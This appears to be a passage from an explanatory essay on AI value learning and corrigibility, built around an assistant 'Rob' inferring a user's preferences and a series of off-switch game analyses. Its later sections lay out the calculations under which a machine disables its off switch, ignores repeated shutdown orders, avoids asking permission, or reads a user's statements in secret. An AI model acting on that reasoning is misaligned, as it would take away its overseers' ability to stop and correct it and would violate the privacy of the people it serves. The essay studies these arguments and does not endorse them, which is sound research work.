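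The errors in these tests came from wrong or incomplete assumptions about the past. When the robot knew that Alice had started in a corner from which she would never have passed the vase, it learned nothing from finding the vase intact, and broke it on the way to its own goal. When it was unsure where she had started, it considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, so it avoided the vase too. When it overestimated how long she had been active, it underestimated her interest in apples, because someone who wanted them a lot would have picked more than two in a hundred steps.

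The method can also miss preferences that people don't need to act on. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. The algorithm also relied on a complete account of how its world worked and a hand-made list of features that might matter to Alice. Lindner, Shah and Abbeel (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced these with learned components. Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of its body in motion, which is still some way short of inferring a household's values from its furniture.

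### Questions

Alice can tell Rob about things she has never done. Rob might ask what she would pay for a quiet room, why she disliked her last hotel, or how she would feel about a kind of trip she has never been offered. Answering these questions doesn't give her a veto, because Rob decides what to do with her answers.

The observation model now has to describe how people answer questions. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. Alice might say yes if Rob asks whether she would like somewhere comfortable after a long journey, but no if he asks whether she wants to spend another 200 euros on a bed, even if both questions are about the same hotel. Rob then needs some idea of how much each wording influenced her answer.

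An advantage of questions is that the machine can choose them. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a method by which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, picks questions according to how much it expects to learn from the answers. The simplest way for such a model to learn from a conversation is to keep the earlier exchanges in its input and state what it now believes. *BED-LLM* reports that this often fails, leaving the model with beliefs that contradict answers it has already received. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models also update their beliefs inaccurately in the game of twenty questions, across model families and release years. Those models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well a model updates when it can reason first.

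### Speech and writing on record

Emails, messages and posts cover far more of a person's life than a booking history. To learn from them, an agent needs an observation model that accounts for the audience, since someone may sound ambitious to her manager and easy-going to her friends without lying to either. *Value Faces* (2026) presents a tool that interprets people's messages in terms of human values and shows them how they have presented themselves in different relationships.

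Language models make it practical to read all this material. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches a person's computer use and writes statements about their activities, knowledge and preferences, each with a level of confidence. An assistant that used the system saw a wedding invitation on the lead author's screen and, without being asked, found somewhere to rent a suit within his budget. Eighteen people let the system read their recent email and then judged its statements about them. They rated the statements 76% accurate overall, and 100% accurate where the system had given its highest confidence.

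In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had less success with a harder task. They gave language models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person would. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without them, and more posts did not reliably help. They did best with people near the average and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both old by 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

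These two results probably differ partly because the teams tried to infer different things. An inbox contains direct evidence that someone needs a suit, but signs of how anxious or agreeable she is are scattered through years of posts. A machine judging thousands of unfamiliar plans on her behalf would depend mainly on general traits and values, for which the evidence is more indirect. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested models on more than 20,000 preferences that simulated users revealed only indirectly over long chat histories, and even the strongest models struggled. In *ComPASS* (2026), access to a user's earlier interactions helped models with over 100 billion parameters match that user's preferences but made general-purpose small models worse at it. A small model specially trained on long interactions did benefit.

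Training can make a model better at inferring people's preferences from their choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied small models that recommend flights to a user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the user picks the best of three flights, and the model can learn from that choice before its next recommendation. Without special training, the model's recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner about a third of the time, no better than chance. They matched 69% of the time after training on the flights that users really preferred, and 84% of the time after training on the ideal reasoner's recommendations.

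Even the ideal reasoner does not always recommend the right flight. The four preferences, each with five possible strengths, allow up to 625 combinations, but four choices among three flights can produce only 81 different sequences. Some users with different preferences must therefore make the same choices, and no reasoner can use those choices to tell them apart.

### Values and errors in planning

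More records would help with the flights. They would not help with a deeper ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Suppose Alice always books at the last minute and pays more as a result. Most people would say that she wants to save money and puts things off. But other combinations of wants and ways of planning predict exactly the same bookings:

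| What Alice wants | How she turns wants into choices |
|---|---|
| To save money | She puts things off |
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks the best option |
| Nothing at all | She follows fixed habits |
| To avoid everything she does | She always picks the worst option |
| To waste money | She plans as in the first row, but with her aims reversed |

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't rule out any reward function. Without some assumption about the planner, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function on which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour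 could.

Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference isn't enough to work out what Alice wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program describes Alice's behaviour, adding that she wants to do exactly that, or that she wants nothing, makes it only slightly longer. The sensible explanation makes it much longer, because it has to state how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. Reversing both her aims and her planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used to determine even whether she wants to save money or waste it.

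Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are among the simplest in any programming language where a few basic operations can be written briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer, citing the variety of human biases and people's disagreements about what counts as rational.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. When Alice complains about the price of her room, a friend takes the complaint as a sign that booking late was a mistake. But the complaint is only more behaviour, and the last row of the table could account for it too. The friend is assuming that complaints like this usually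 reveal what someone values.

Machines could therefore still learn a great deal from behaviour once designers give them some good assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number will be enough. The noisily rational rule is one such assumption. It doesn't allow for procrastination, so it can explain Alice's late bookings only as chance or a preference for booking late. A machine that relied on it would become increasingly confident in the wrong answer as the bookings accumulated.

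### Brain scans and simulations

If behaviour is ambiguous, a machine might study the brain that produces it. Some writers on alignment have imagined a machine that scans people's brains neuron by neuron without harming them, perhaps using nanotechnology, so that it doesn't have to rely on their own unreliable guesses about what they value. In the debate over fully updated deference, this machine is the extreme case of an agent that could learn everything without asking. People who use the example need such scanning to be possible only in principle, for a machine far more advanced than today's.

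Neuroscientists are nowhere near able to scan a human brain in enough detail to simulate it. Functional MRI, the usual way to watch a living human brain at work, tracks blood flow, and each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Implanted electrodes can follow individual cells, but only a few thousand at most out of roughly 86 billion. Researchers can trace the connections between neurons by imaging thin slices of dead tissue with electron microscopes. The FlyWire consortium used this method to complete a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. Maps like this leave out much of what a simulation would need, including how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience.

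Even a perfect simulation might add less than it seems to. If Rob could run a copy of Alice in any situation, Rob would know how she would act in every case, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes this knowledge. The simulation would predict that she will book late again next year, and every row of the table would still fit.

A scan could do better if it revealed how she reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this in an appendix with a different Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. The two motives are opposites in this game but lead to the same move. Someone who could read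 her decision procedure might see whether she estimates the odds from the cards and calls when a win is likely, or studies Bob and calls when a win is unlikely.

That only works if the reader knows what the parts of the procedure stand for. The appendix gives its variables helpful names, including one for Bob's behaviour, but neurons have no labels. Tsvilodub and colleagues' work on flight recommendations illustrates the difficulty, even though they could inspect everything inside their model. They found estimates of the user's preferences in its middle layers by training a decoder on the ideal reasoner's beliefs, which they already knew. Nobody has a list of a person's true values on which to train a similar decoder for the brain. Finding the estimates also didn't show what the model did with them, and decoding accuracy did not predict how closely the model's choices followed the ideal.

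Even if the machine knew what every signal stood for, it would still need a rule for identifying Alice's values. A complete scan of the original Alice might show that she feels pleasure at pictures of the expensive hotel, expects to feel guilty about the bill, would refuse to stay there when tired but agree when rested, and would be glad a year later that she had gone. All of these could be physical facts about her brain, but they conflict, and the scan doesn't contain a rule for deciding which of them count as her values or how to weigh them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be.

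Brain data could still help a good deal once someone has supplied such a rule. If the rule counted only what Alice would endorse after reflection, a scan might help predict what that would be, and it might show that her late bookings come from dread of paperwork. But people would need a way to check the results. If the machine inferred that Alice really wants the expensive hotel and she denied it, the machine might be right about something she doesn't know about herself, or it might have a bug. The natural test is to ask her many questions whose answers she is sure of and compare her answers with the machine's.

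### What a stop command adds

A stop command from Alice is evidence too, and it compares differently with each of these sources:

| Source | What it can reveal that a stop command does not | What a stop command can reveal that the source may not |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices | How she trades price against comfort | Her view of this hotel, now |
| The state of her surroundings | Preferences she never thought to mention | Objections to things she has had no occasion to prevent |
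| Answers to questions | Her reasons, and her views on plans that don't yet exist | What she decides when her answer takes effect |
| Speech and writing | Her concerns across many parts of life | A judgement she means for the machine, not for friends or colleagues |
| A scan or simulation | In principle, how she would respond to any proposal | Anything she has learned since the scan |

A stop command carries little information. In the original hotel case, Rob expects Alice to approve with probability 0.6, so her answer carries 0.97 bits, slightly less than a fair coin toss. If all the houses in Laidlaw and colleagues' game were equally likely, a builder who could only answer yes or no would need to give at least 1,329 answers to identify the right one. The assistant needs far less input because real houses have regular shapes and because each block the builder places tells it more than a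 yes or no would. The other sources provide much more information about what people want in general.

The command's advantage is its relevance. Alice gives it in response to the plan in front of her, using whatever she knows at that moment, and she knows that Rob will act on it. For example, she may have heard that her trip is cancelled, which no study of her tastes would reveal. Rob can also take her choice as a deliberate message, as with the block at the side.

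Rob still needs an observation model to learn from the command. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to the command as much as to any other behaviour, since an Alice with reversed aims and reversed planning would press the switch at the same moments. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that Alice is rational, or nearly so. But if Rob defers to the command, Alice doesn't get the hotel she refused, even if Rob is entirely wrong about why she refused it. Her bank statements, emails and brain scan can protect her from a bad booking only if Rob interprets them correctly.

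## Whether continued learning gives a reason to resist shutdown

When Alice refuses a hotel, Rob can drop the booking and keep learning what she wants from her email. Independent learning conflicts with obedience only if obeying would end the learning, as it would if Alice switched Rob off for good. Rob would then lose both the plan she objected to and any better plan it might have found by studying her further.

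How much is lost by shutting down depends on what happens afterward. The off-switch game gives shutdown a value of zero. Arbital's page on fully updated deference assumes that people carry on without the machine and do fairly well by their own standards, which makes the case for obedience stronger.

### The policy missing from the case for shutdown

The machine in Arbital's argument has three candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, and assigns each a probability of being the right one. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The machine also believes that people left to themselves will bring about an outcome that scores fairly well under whichever function is right.

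The machine starts by working mostly towards U1, and then sees its programmers heading for the off switch. They would hardly do that if U1 were right, so it rules out U1 and gives U2 and U3 a probability of one half each. Arbital first considers five policies. The machine can carry on with U1, switch to U2, switch to U3, aim for the best average of U2 and U3, or shut down and leave the outcome to people. Shutting down is best when

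Σ P(i) × Ui(hᵢ) > max Σ P(i) × Ui(x)

Here hᵢ is the outcome people would reach if Uᵢ were right, and the maximum is over every outcome x that the machine could bring about, which covers the other four policies. People can do better in this comparison even if they are much less capable than the machine, because their actions depend on which utility function is right, while the machine has to pick one x without knowing.

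Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose these are equally likely, a matching outcome is worth 1, a mismatch is worth 0, and people left to themselves achieve 0.6 whichever theory is right. Acting on a guess is then worth 1/3, or 1/2 once the programmers' attempt to shut the machine down has ruled out blue paperclips. Shutdown is worth 0.6 in both cases. With a million theories, a guess would be worth almost nothing, so the machine would prefer shutdown even if people did only slightly better than that.

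The argument fails if a compromise would satisfy every theory reasonably well. If half the possible supply of red paperclips were worth 0.7 to people who wanted them, and the same were true of staples, the machine could make half of each and be sure of 0.7, so it would do better to carry on than to shut down. Arbital makes the same point about a universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples.

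Arbital then adds a sixth policy, which is to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible, and optimise whatever the evidence supports. If learning settles the matter at a cost of c, this is worth 1 − c:

| Policy | Three theories open | Two theories left |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Shut down | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stay on, learn, then act | 1 − c | 1 − c |

The machine does better to resist whenever c is below 0.4. In Alexander's comic version of the argument, learning takes a single question. The programmers tell a machine whose goal is to make paperclips in their favourite colour that it should let them switch it off, since only they know the colour. It asks them, they say red, and it no longer needs them. Adding more theories would give little protection, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish a million possibilities.

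The threshold of 0.4 holds only if learning always gives the right answer. If the machine expects to be right only 80% of the time, staying on is worth 0.8 − c, and it resists only if c is below 0.2. The 0.6 might also be too low, because people who switch off a machine need not then manage alone. They could repair and restart it, or build a better one. If they would reach 0.9 that way, even a machine that always learns the right answer gains by resisting only if c is below 0.1. If it expected its successor to learn just as well with no further loss of value, it would gain nothing by resisting.

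But the machine would judge its successor by its own rule for turning evidence into values. According to Arbital's page, if the programmers planned to change that rule, the machine would expect the new version to end up pursuing different goals, and would resist the change much as a machine with a fixed objective would. So the prospect of repair makes shutdown more attractive to the machine only if it approves of the repair.

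### How future learning affects present conduct

Arbital argues that a machine could resist shutdown before it has finished learning, because it can anticipate the end of its learning. It doesn't know which of the three theories will turn out to be right, but it expects to do better than 0.6 by pursuing whichever one does. Since it would prefer to stay on under every theory, it can act on that preference without knowing which is true.

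Suppose that c is 0.1, so that learning first is worth 0.9. Suppose also that the machine assigns a one in five chance to being switched off before it has finished, for reasons unrelated to how well it would have done. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Disabling the switch is worth 0.9 minus any loss from disabling it. The machine would therefore disable the switch if that loss were less than 0.06, even before anyone had objected to anything.

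Arbital's general version of the argument relies on a fact about Bayesian reasoning. If an agent can foresee that new evidence will on average make it more confident of something, it should already be more confident now. An advanced machine should be at least as good as people at forecasting its own later views. So if its designers can predict that it would want to run things without interference once it had seen all the evidence, the machine can predict this too, and will behave as if it had already seen that evidence. The page suggests that even reasoning below the human level might be enough to make this prediction.

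The machine does not behave "as if it had already seen it" in every respect. While all three theories remain possible, it still has a reason to ask people about colours, which a fully informed machine would not. But the argument requires only that the machine treat shutdown now as it would once fully informed, and the calculation above shows how that can happen.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley leads to a similar conclusion without reference to learning. As David Thorstad describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem covers an agent that predicts what it would do later and takes this into account when choosing what to do now. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses a shutdown button, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button in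 itself.

A machine could resist shutdown in milder ways than disabling a switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which a machine with a faulty model of human values is hard-coded to obey any order to shut down. The machine knows that people's instructions are occasionally wrong, so it takes a route on which they cannot give the order. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark suggests that a machine with a settled goal might make itself indispensable, or influence the people who could stop it, if this would set back its goal less than removing them or complying. Clark exempts machines that are truly uncertain about their goals, provided their uncertainty is well calibrated and people are rational. Arbital's argument counts against that exemption for any machine that expects its uncertainty to end.

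Thorstad objects that such arguments overlook what a machine learns when people ask it to shut down. A request is a credible sign that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are, and a machine that takes this into account may come to prefer shutdown. The worse the possible failure, the less likely it has to be for the machine to prefer shutdown. Suppose the machine expects 0.9 from staying on if there is no failure, and 0.6 from shutdown. If a failure is worth 0, the machine prefers shutdown when the probability of failure is above one third. If a failure is worth −10, the threshold is just under 3%.

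The sixth policy also gets around this objection. A machine that took the request seriously might stay on, find out what had alarmed people, and change its plans. If they feared that it would melt down their cars to make paperclips, it could leave the cars alone. The request is then a reason to shut down only if investigating would itself be dangerous, or if the machine expects to miss the danger even after looking for it. Arbital makes this point about every kind of warning, since a machine might add the warning to its evidence and continue as before.

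### Observing as an action that people may refuse

Russell answers that continuing to observe is an action like any other. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published in October 2022, he substitutes "do nothing, keep observing" for action a in the off-switch game. The machine should then announce that it would like to keep observing and give people a chance to stop it, unless it already knows what they will decide. Russell asks what the problem is if observing is "absolutely guaranteed to be harmless", but says people might well object if the machine was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line.

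Suppose the machine sees a one in ten chance that further study will do enough damage to make the result worthless. Studying people without permission is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the machine asks first, and people refuse exactly when the study would do damage, it gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87. Asking is better, even though the machine would rather study people without permission than shut down. Arbital's sixth policy leaves out asking first because the policy is based on the assumption that nobody could reasonably object to learning.

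As in the hotel case, the surer the machine is that its plan is safe, the less human error it will tolerate. Here it stops asking once people would refuse more than about 22% of harmless studies. If the chance of damage falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the limit falls to about 2%. The machine can also choose how to learn. It could read copies of old emails, for example, instead of running a study that blocks railway lines. A machine that picks the least disruptive method may come very close to Russell's harmless case.

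Studying people may be harmless even if the action that follows is not. Under Russell's scheme, the machine would still have to propose that action first. But by then it would be confident that it knew what people would decide, and Russell accepts that a machine certain of their decision is indifferent between asking and going ahead. A small disadvantage to asking, or a small chance that people would answer wrongly, would be enough to make it go ahead.

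Yudkowsky's contribution to the exchange deals with this last stage. It answers an earlier statement by Russell, not his remarks about observing, which Alexander printed later. Russell had written that a machine starting from a weak prior would gradually narrow down its beliefs and would meanwhile act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops exploring before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts. He added that it can foresee reaching that point and "will act to defend itself now".

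Russell's argument shows that wanting to learn more gives the machine no reason to bypass people who are well informed and reliable. The earlier calculation, in which the machine would give up as much as 0.06 to disable its switch, is consistent with this because it assumed that people might switch off a machine that would have reached 0.9 and get 0.6 instead. People who knew where the machine was heading would stop it only if it was going to end up below 0.6, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. The machine therefore has a reason to defend itself in advance only if it expects people to stop it when, by its own estimate, they shouldn't.

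Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about values is a temporary reason to defer, and that the machine can know this from the start, but not that every machine that is still learning would resist shutdown. Whether one would depends on how often it expects people to stop it wrongly. The two men disagree about the case where the machine's own estimate is wrong. Alexander thinks their main disagreement is whether a machine could acquire a mistaken model of human values that nobody could correct. If it could, people would have good reason to stop the machine, but it would regard being stopped as an error.

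A rational person can also switch off a machine that should have been left running. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine with private information may have a reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose Alice notices a machine copying files at night. She knows that half the machines that do this are finishing a useful study, worth 0.9, and half have broken down and will achieve nothing. Letting it continue is worth 0.45 on average and switching it off is worth 0.6, so she is right to switch it off. But if the machine has information showing that it is working properly, it can gain 0.3 by stopping her, because finishing the study is worth 0.9 rather than 0.6. It could tell her this, but she might have no way to check.

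*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that giving people more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less, though both seem like obvious solutions. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, explains that this can happen because the machine's decision to wait itself conveys information. He avoids the problem by ranking deference above the machine's other aims instead of relying on uncertainty to make it defer.

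### A hundred rounds with an off switch

The original off-switch game lasts one round, so a machine that shuts down gives up no later opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer games for future work. Freedman and Gleave (2022) analyse a version with many rounds in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. In each round, the machine can take action a or b, propose one of them, do nothing or switch itself off. The human can order it to switch off but cannot force it to, so the machine must choose whether to obey.

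In their example there are 100 rounds. Action a loses one point each time and action b gains one, but the machine doesn't know this. It proposes action a, and the human tells it to switch off. If this were the only round, it would obey and accept a score of zero. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose action b in the next. The human approves, and the machine scores 99. Doing nothing loses no points, so even a 1% chance that action b was good would have given an expected score of about one point, compared with zero for obeying. An optimal machine therefore disobeys the order as long as it has another action to suggest.

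This machine learns everything it knows by asking the human questions, without going through anyone's records, and it stays on so that it can ask another. So a machine that learns only by consulting people can still have a reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown also ends the consultation.

The machine does respect her verdict on a, in that it never carries a out. The disobedient machines in Freedman and Gleave's examples generally pause or look for more information, and seldom go ahead with the plan that the human rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest that such "near-corrigible" behaviour might prevent the worst outcomes. They leave open how often optimal machines would behave this way, and people still can't switch off a machine that stays on after a shutdown order, even if it does nothing harmful.

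Part of the trouble is that the human has only two answers. "Off" has to serve both for "don't do that" and for "stop altogether", and the machine reasonably takes it as the first. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. If she is rational and knows what both actions are worth, her answer to a proposal of a now tells the machine more:

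| Her answer | What it implies about a | What it implies about b |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Worth doing | Nothing certain |
| Wait | Not worth doing | Worth doing |
| Off | Not worth doing | Not worth doing |

In the example, she would say "wait", and the machine would then propose b. If she says "off", the machine can conclude it has nothing useful left to offer, so it has no reason to disobey.

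### How far the "wait" message reaches

A machine that stays on but does nothing for 99 rounds scores zero, the same as one that switches itself off. The machine therefore has no reason to disobey an instruction to switch off, but no reason to obey it either. If it suspects even slightly that "off" was a mistake, staying on becomes the better choice.

Suppose the machine starts out thinking b is equally likely to be good or bad. If b is good, the human should answer the first proposal with "wait", but one time in ten she says "off" by mistake. If b is bad, she always says "off". After hearing "off" once, the machine still gives b a 1 in 11 chance of being good. It then proposes b, which she would approve nine times out of ten if b were good, so the proposal is worth about 8 points. If asking loses no points, the machine will keep asking no matter how often she says "off", because the chance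 it gives b of being good never reaches zero.

This changes if the machine loses any points by asking. If it loses one point for each further proposal, it still makes the second one. If she answers "off" again, the chance that b is good falls to about 1 in 100 and another proposal is worth only about 0.9 points, so the machine switches itself off. A human who makes a mistake one time in ten can therefore stop this machine by giving the order twice. In a game of 10,000 rounds she would have to give it four times, because the machine has more to gain from b.

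Repeating the order works only if her mistakes are independent, like slips of the tongue. If the machine thinks she has a fixed and mistaken opinion of b, a second "off" gives it almost no new information. It may then stop proposing b, since she would only refuse again, but it would have a reason to carry out b without asking her, and the "wait" message would provide no protection.

Freedman and Gleave expect more mistakes as plans get longer, because long plans are hard to judge. They suggest consulting people about only one small, simple action at a time, although such frequent consultation is itself a burden. A commenter on the post objected that small actions can be harder to judge than large ones. Someone who had to approve each bit of data that a machine sent over the internet would have no idea what the whole message would do. One of the post's authors replied that they shared this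 concern and that choosing the right scale was an unsolved problem.

The repair also requires the human to know whether anything the machine might propose in the remaining rounds would be worth having, because her choice between "wait" and "off" depends on it. This is easy when the only actions are a and b and she already knows their values. But if the machine has thought of a third action that she has never heard of, her "off" reflects her opinion of a and b only, and the machine may reasonably stay on to tell her about the third. She could say "wait" whenever she was unsure, but there might always be some plan she hadn't heard of, so she would hardly ever be able to say "off".

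In the repaired game, the machine obeys an order to shut down because it believes the order means it has nothing good left to offer. But people usually shut a machine down because they have stopped trusting it, perhaps including its understanding of what they say. If the machine has already misjudged what people want, it may be sure that it still has something good to offer and treat the order as another human mistake. Carey gives a multi-step example in which a machine with an error in its reward function ignores the order to shut down, regardless of what it has learned from people.

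The repaired game also has no source of evidence besides the human. Suppose the machine could also read her records to find out whether b is good. After two orders to switch off, it puts the chance that b is good at about 1 in 100. With 98 rounds left, finding out would raise its expected score by almost a full point. Asking her again would lose it a full point, so it won't ask. But if reading the records would lose it only half a point, it does better to stay on and read them. Whether it obeys then depends on how many points it would lose by learning without her.

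## What each way of learning costs

A machine that can either ask people or investigate them will weigh the drawbacks of each. Going through Alice's records might take Rob so long that the hotel fills up, and asking her might interrupt a meeting. If the drawbacks of investigating are large enough, Rob will ask her even though it could find the answer alone.

### When study is worth its price

In the original hotel case, deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 18 points. Suppose instead that her verdict is wrong with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. The bookings she would like contribute 18 points to Rob's expected utility, and the ones she would dislike would take away 8. Deferring to her is then worth

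18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e

Rob could also study her records, work out whether she would like the hotel, and decide alone. If the study gives the wrong answer with probability d and costs c points, it is worth 18 − 26d − c. If asking her costs q points, deferring is worth 18 − 26e − q. Study is therefore the better choice when

c − q < 26 × (e − d)

The left side is how much more it costs to study the records than to ask Alice, and the right side is the value of the records' greater accuracy. If Alice is wrong 5% of the time and the records are never wrong, the right side is 1.3, so Rob will study the records if the extra cost is below 1.3 points. If the records were wrong 10% of the time, the right side would be −1.3, and Rob would study them only if asking cost over 1.3 points more.

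A small difference in cost can thus be enough to keep Rob asking about one hotel, but the difference needed grows with the stakes. If every booking mattered a thousand times as much to Alice, the same 5% error rate would make flawless records worth up to 1,300 points more than a question. Costs that determine how Rob learns about a hotel might therefore matter little in a decision about a city's water supply.

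Study also has a greater advantage when Rob can reuse what it learns. Suppose Alice takes 50 trips a year and Rob could learn what it needs to know for all of them by reading her records once. Otherwise, it would have to ask her a question for each trip. If each question loses 0.2 points, study is better as long as reading the records loses fewer than 50 × (0.2 + 1.3) = 75 points. That assumes her tastes and circumstances stay the same all year, since Rob can't learn about later changes from old records.

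### Time, attention and harm

Rob is trying to maximise Alice's utility, so a drawback of a way of learning matters to Rob only if Rob thinks it makes her worse off. Different drawbacks do so in different ways, and not all of them make asking the better choice.

Investigation mainly uses time and resources, such as computing power and the days that pass before Rob books anything. Russell had this kind of use in mind when he mentioned scarce resources and blocked railway lines. Investigation tends to need less of both as machines improve. A faster Rob could read ten years of email in a second, but Alice would take as long as ever to answer a question, so waiting for people may be the slowest way for a very fast machine to learn.

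Asking mainly uses human attention. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that carry out long tasks, divides the cost of a question into three parts. A question interrupts the person, it holds up the work until she replies, and too many questions make her trust the agent less. The researchers think an ideal agent asks when the information is worth more than these costs combined. They measured the benefits and costs separately and left combining them in one calculation to later work.

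Harm to the people under study can make investigation much worse than asking. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice would hate having Rob read her bank statements, and that she would lose 20 points if so. The expected harm is 2 points. If the statements are never wrong, Alice is wrong 5% of the time and the other downsides are equal, the statements' greater accuracy is worth only 1.3 points, so Rob asks her about the hotel instead. If Rob put the chance at 5%, the expected harm would be only 1 point, and Rob would read the statements.

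Her objection therefore protects her only to the extent that Rob already expects it. If Rob's prior left out privacy, Rob would count no harm at all, and might learn that she minded only by reading her complaints afterwards. Rob could ask permission first, but that would interrupt her, so it might as well ask about the hotel instead. Asking permission makes more sense when one "yes" would cover many later decisions.

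What Rob counts as harm also matters. If he counts only Alice's distress, he can reduce the expected harm by reading her statements in secret. With a one in twenty chance that she finds out, a loss of 20 points becomes an expected loss of 1. If he counts her wish that nobody read them, secrecy doesn't help, because reading them violates that wish even if she never finds out.

Almost everyone would object to a machine scanning their brain without consent, and a machine with even a rough idea of human values would know this. Far fewer people would mind it reading their public posts. A machine that gives up scanning for this reason can therefore switch to a method people mind less, such as reading those posts, instead of going back to asking them, and still decide for itself what to do.

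### Obedience as something people want

In the off-switch game, the machine obeys an order because it learns something about U from the order. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes another reason to obey. He imagines a machine that acts on people's short-term preferences, including their preference to be able to correct it. When the person in charge presses the switch, this machine turns off because that is what she wants. It doesn't need to learn anything from the order, and its designers don't have to balance its incentives carefully.

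Rob can weigh such a preference in the price formula, much like Alice's objection to being overruled. If she would lose r points when Rob decides without her, study is better only when

c + r − q < 26 × (e − d)

If Alice really does want the last word, r doesn't shrink as Rob learns, unlike its uncertainty about hotels. Learning more about her would only make Rob surer that she wants it. With e at 5%, d at zero and the other costs equal, Rob keeps deferring whenever r is above 1.3, even though its own study would always be right. r resembles a penalty that designers might add, but it comes from what Alice wants.

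Rob has to know about r, but Christiano thinks this is easy. A machine doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want it to stop when they press "off", or that they don't want it to lie to them. He expects more capable machines to predict this better. Yudkowsky has suggested it only looks easy from a human point of view. Christiano replies that predicting whether a plan would mislead someone is simple compared with inventing the deception. He sets aside whether a machine that learned to make such predictions in training would still make them reliably in unfamiliar situations. For that he would rely mainly on adversarial training, which trains a system on cases chosen to make it fail.

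The preference may still be too weak when the stakes are high. An r of 5 points is enough for one hotel but not when accuracy is worth 1,300. People may care more about keeping control of important decisions, so r would rise with the stakes, but it might not rise fast enough. Christiano's machine is less prone to this problem because it serves short-term preferences. It would count benefits a century from now only as far as people want them today, so it couldn't easily use a distant gain to justify ignoring Alice this afternoon.

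Christiano contrasts a machine that defers to correction with one that pursues people's long-term values and obeys only because obedience serves those values. A slight difference between the second machine's values and people's could make the machine and people adversaries. He says this can also happen in assistance games if the machine infers values slightly different from those people would reach on reflection.

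### Asking less because it costs something

The more points an investigation uses up, the stronger the case for asking Alice, but if asking uses up too many points, she may have no say at all. Booking the original hotel without any inquiry is worth 10 points, so asking is worthwhile only if q is less than 8 − 26e. If Alice is wrong 5% of the time, Rob will give up as many as 6.7 points to ask her. The confident Rob, who is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, will give up at most half a point, even if she is never wrong.

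In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave apply this to games with many rounds. If a machine consults people in every round, the burden on them grows in proportion to the length of the game. An optimal machine will usually reject plans that involve so much consultation, and will sometimes do things of uncertain value without first offering anyone a veto. This works against the paper's own suggestion of consulting people about one small step at a time.

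If Alice is perfectly reliable, asking her avoids all the expected harm of going ahead unasked, so Rob asks only when that harm is greater than q. Suppose q is 0.5 and a plan's expected harm is 0.4, which could mean a 2% chance of losing 20 points or a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 4,000. Rob doesn't ask in either case. If Rob's probabilities are right, Alice would want this on average, because the questions would be more trouble than they were worth. But if the chance of losing 4,000 is really 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 4 points and she would have wanted Rob to ask. People are bad at estimating rare dangers, and a machine that learned from them might be too.

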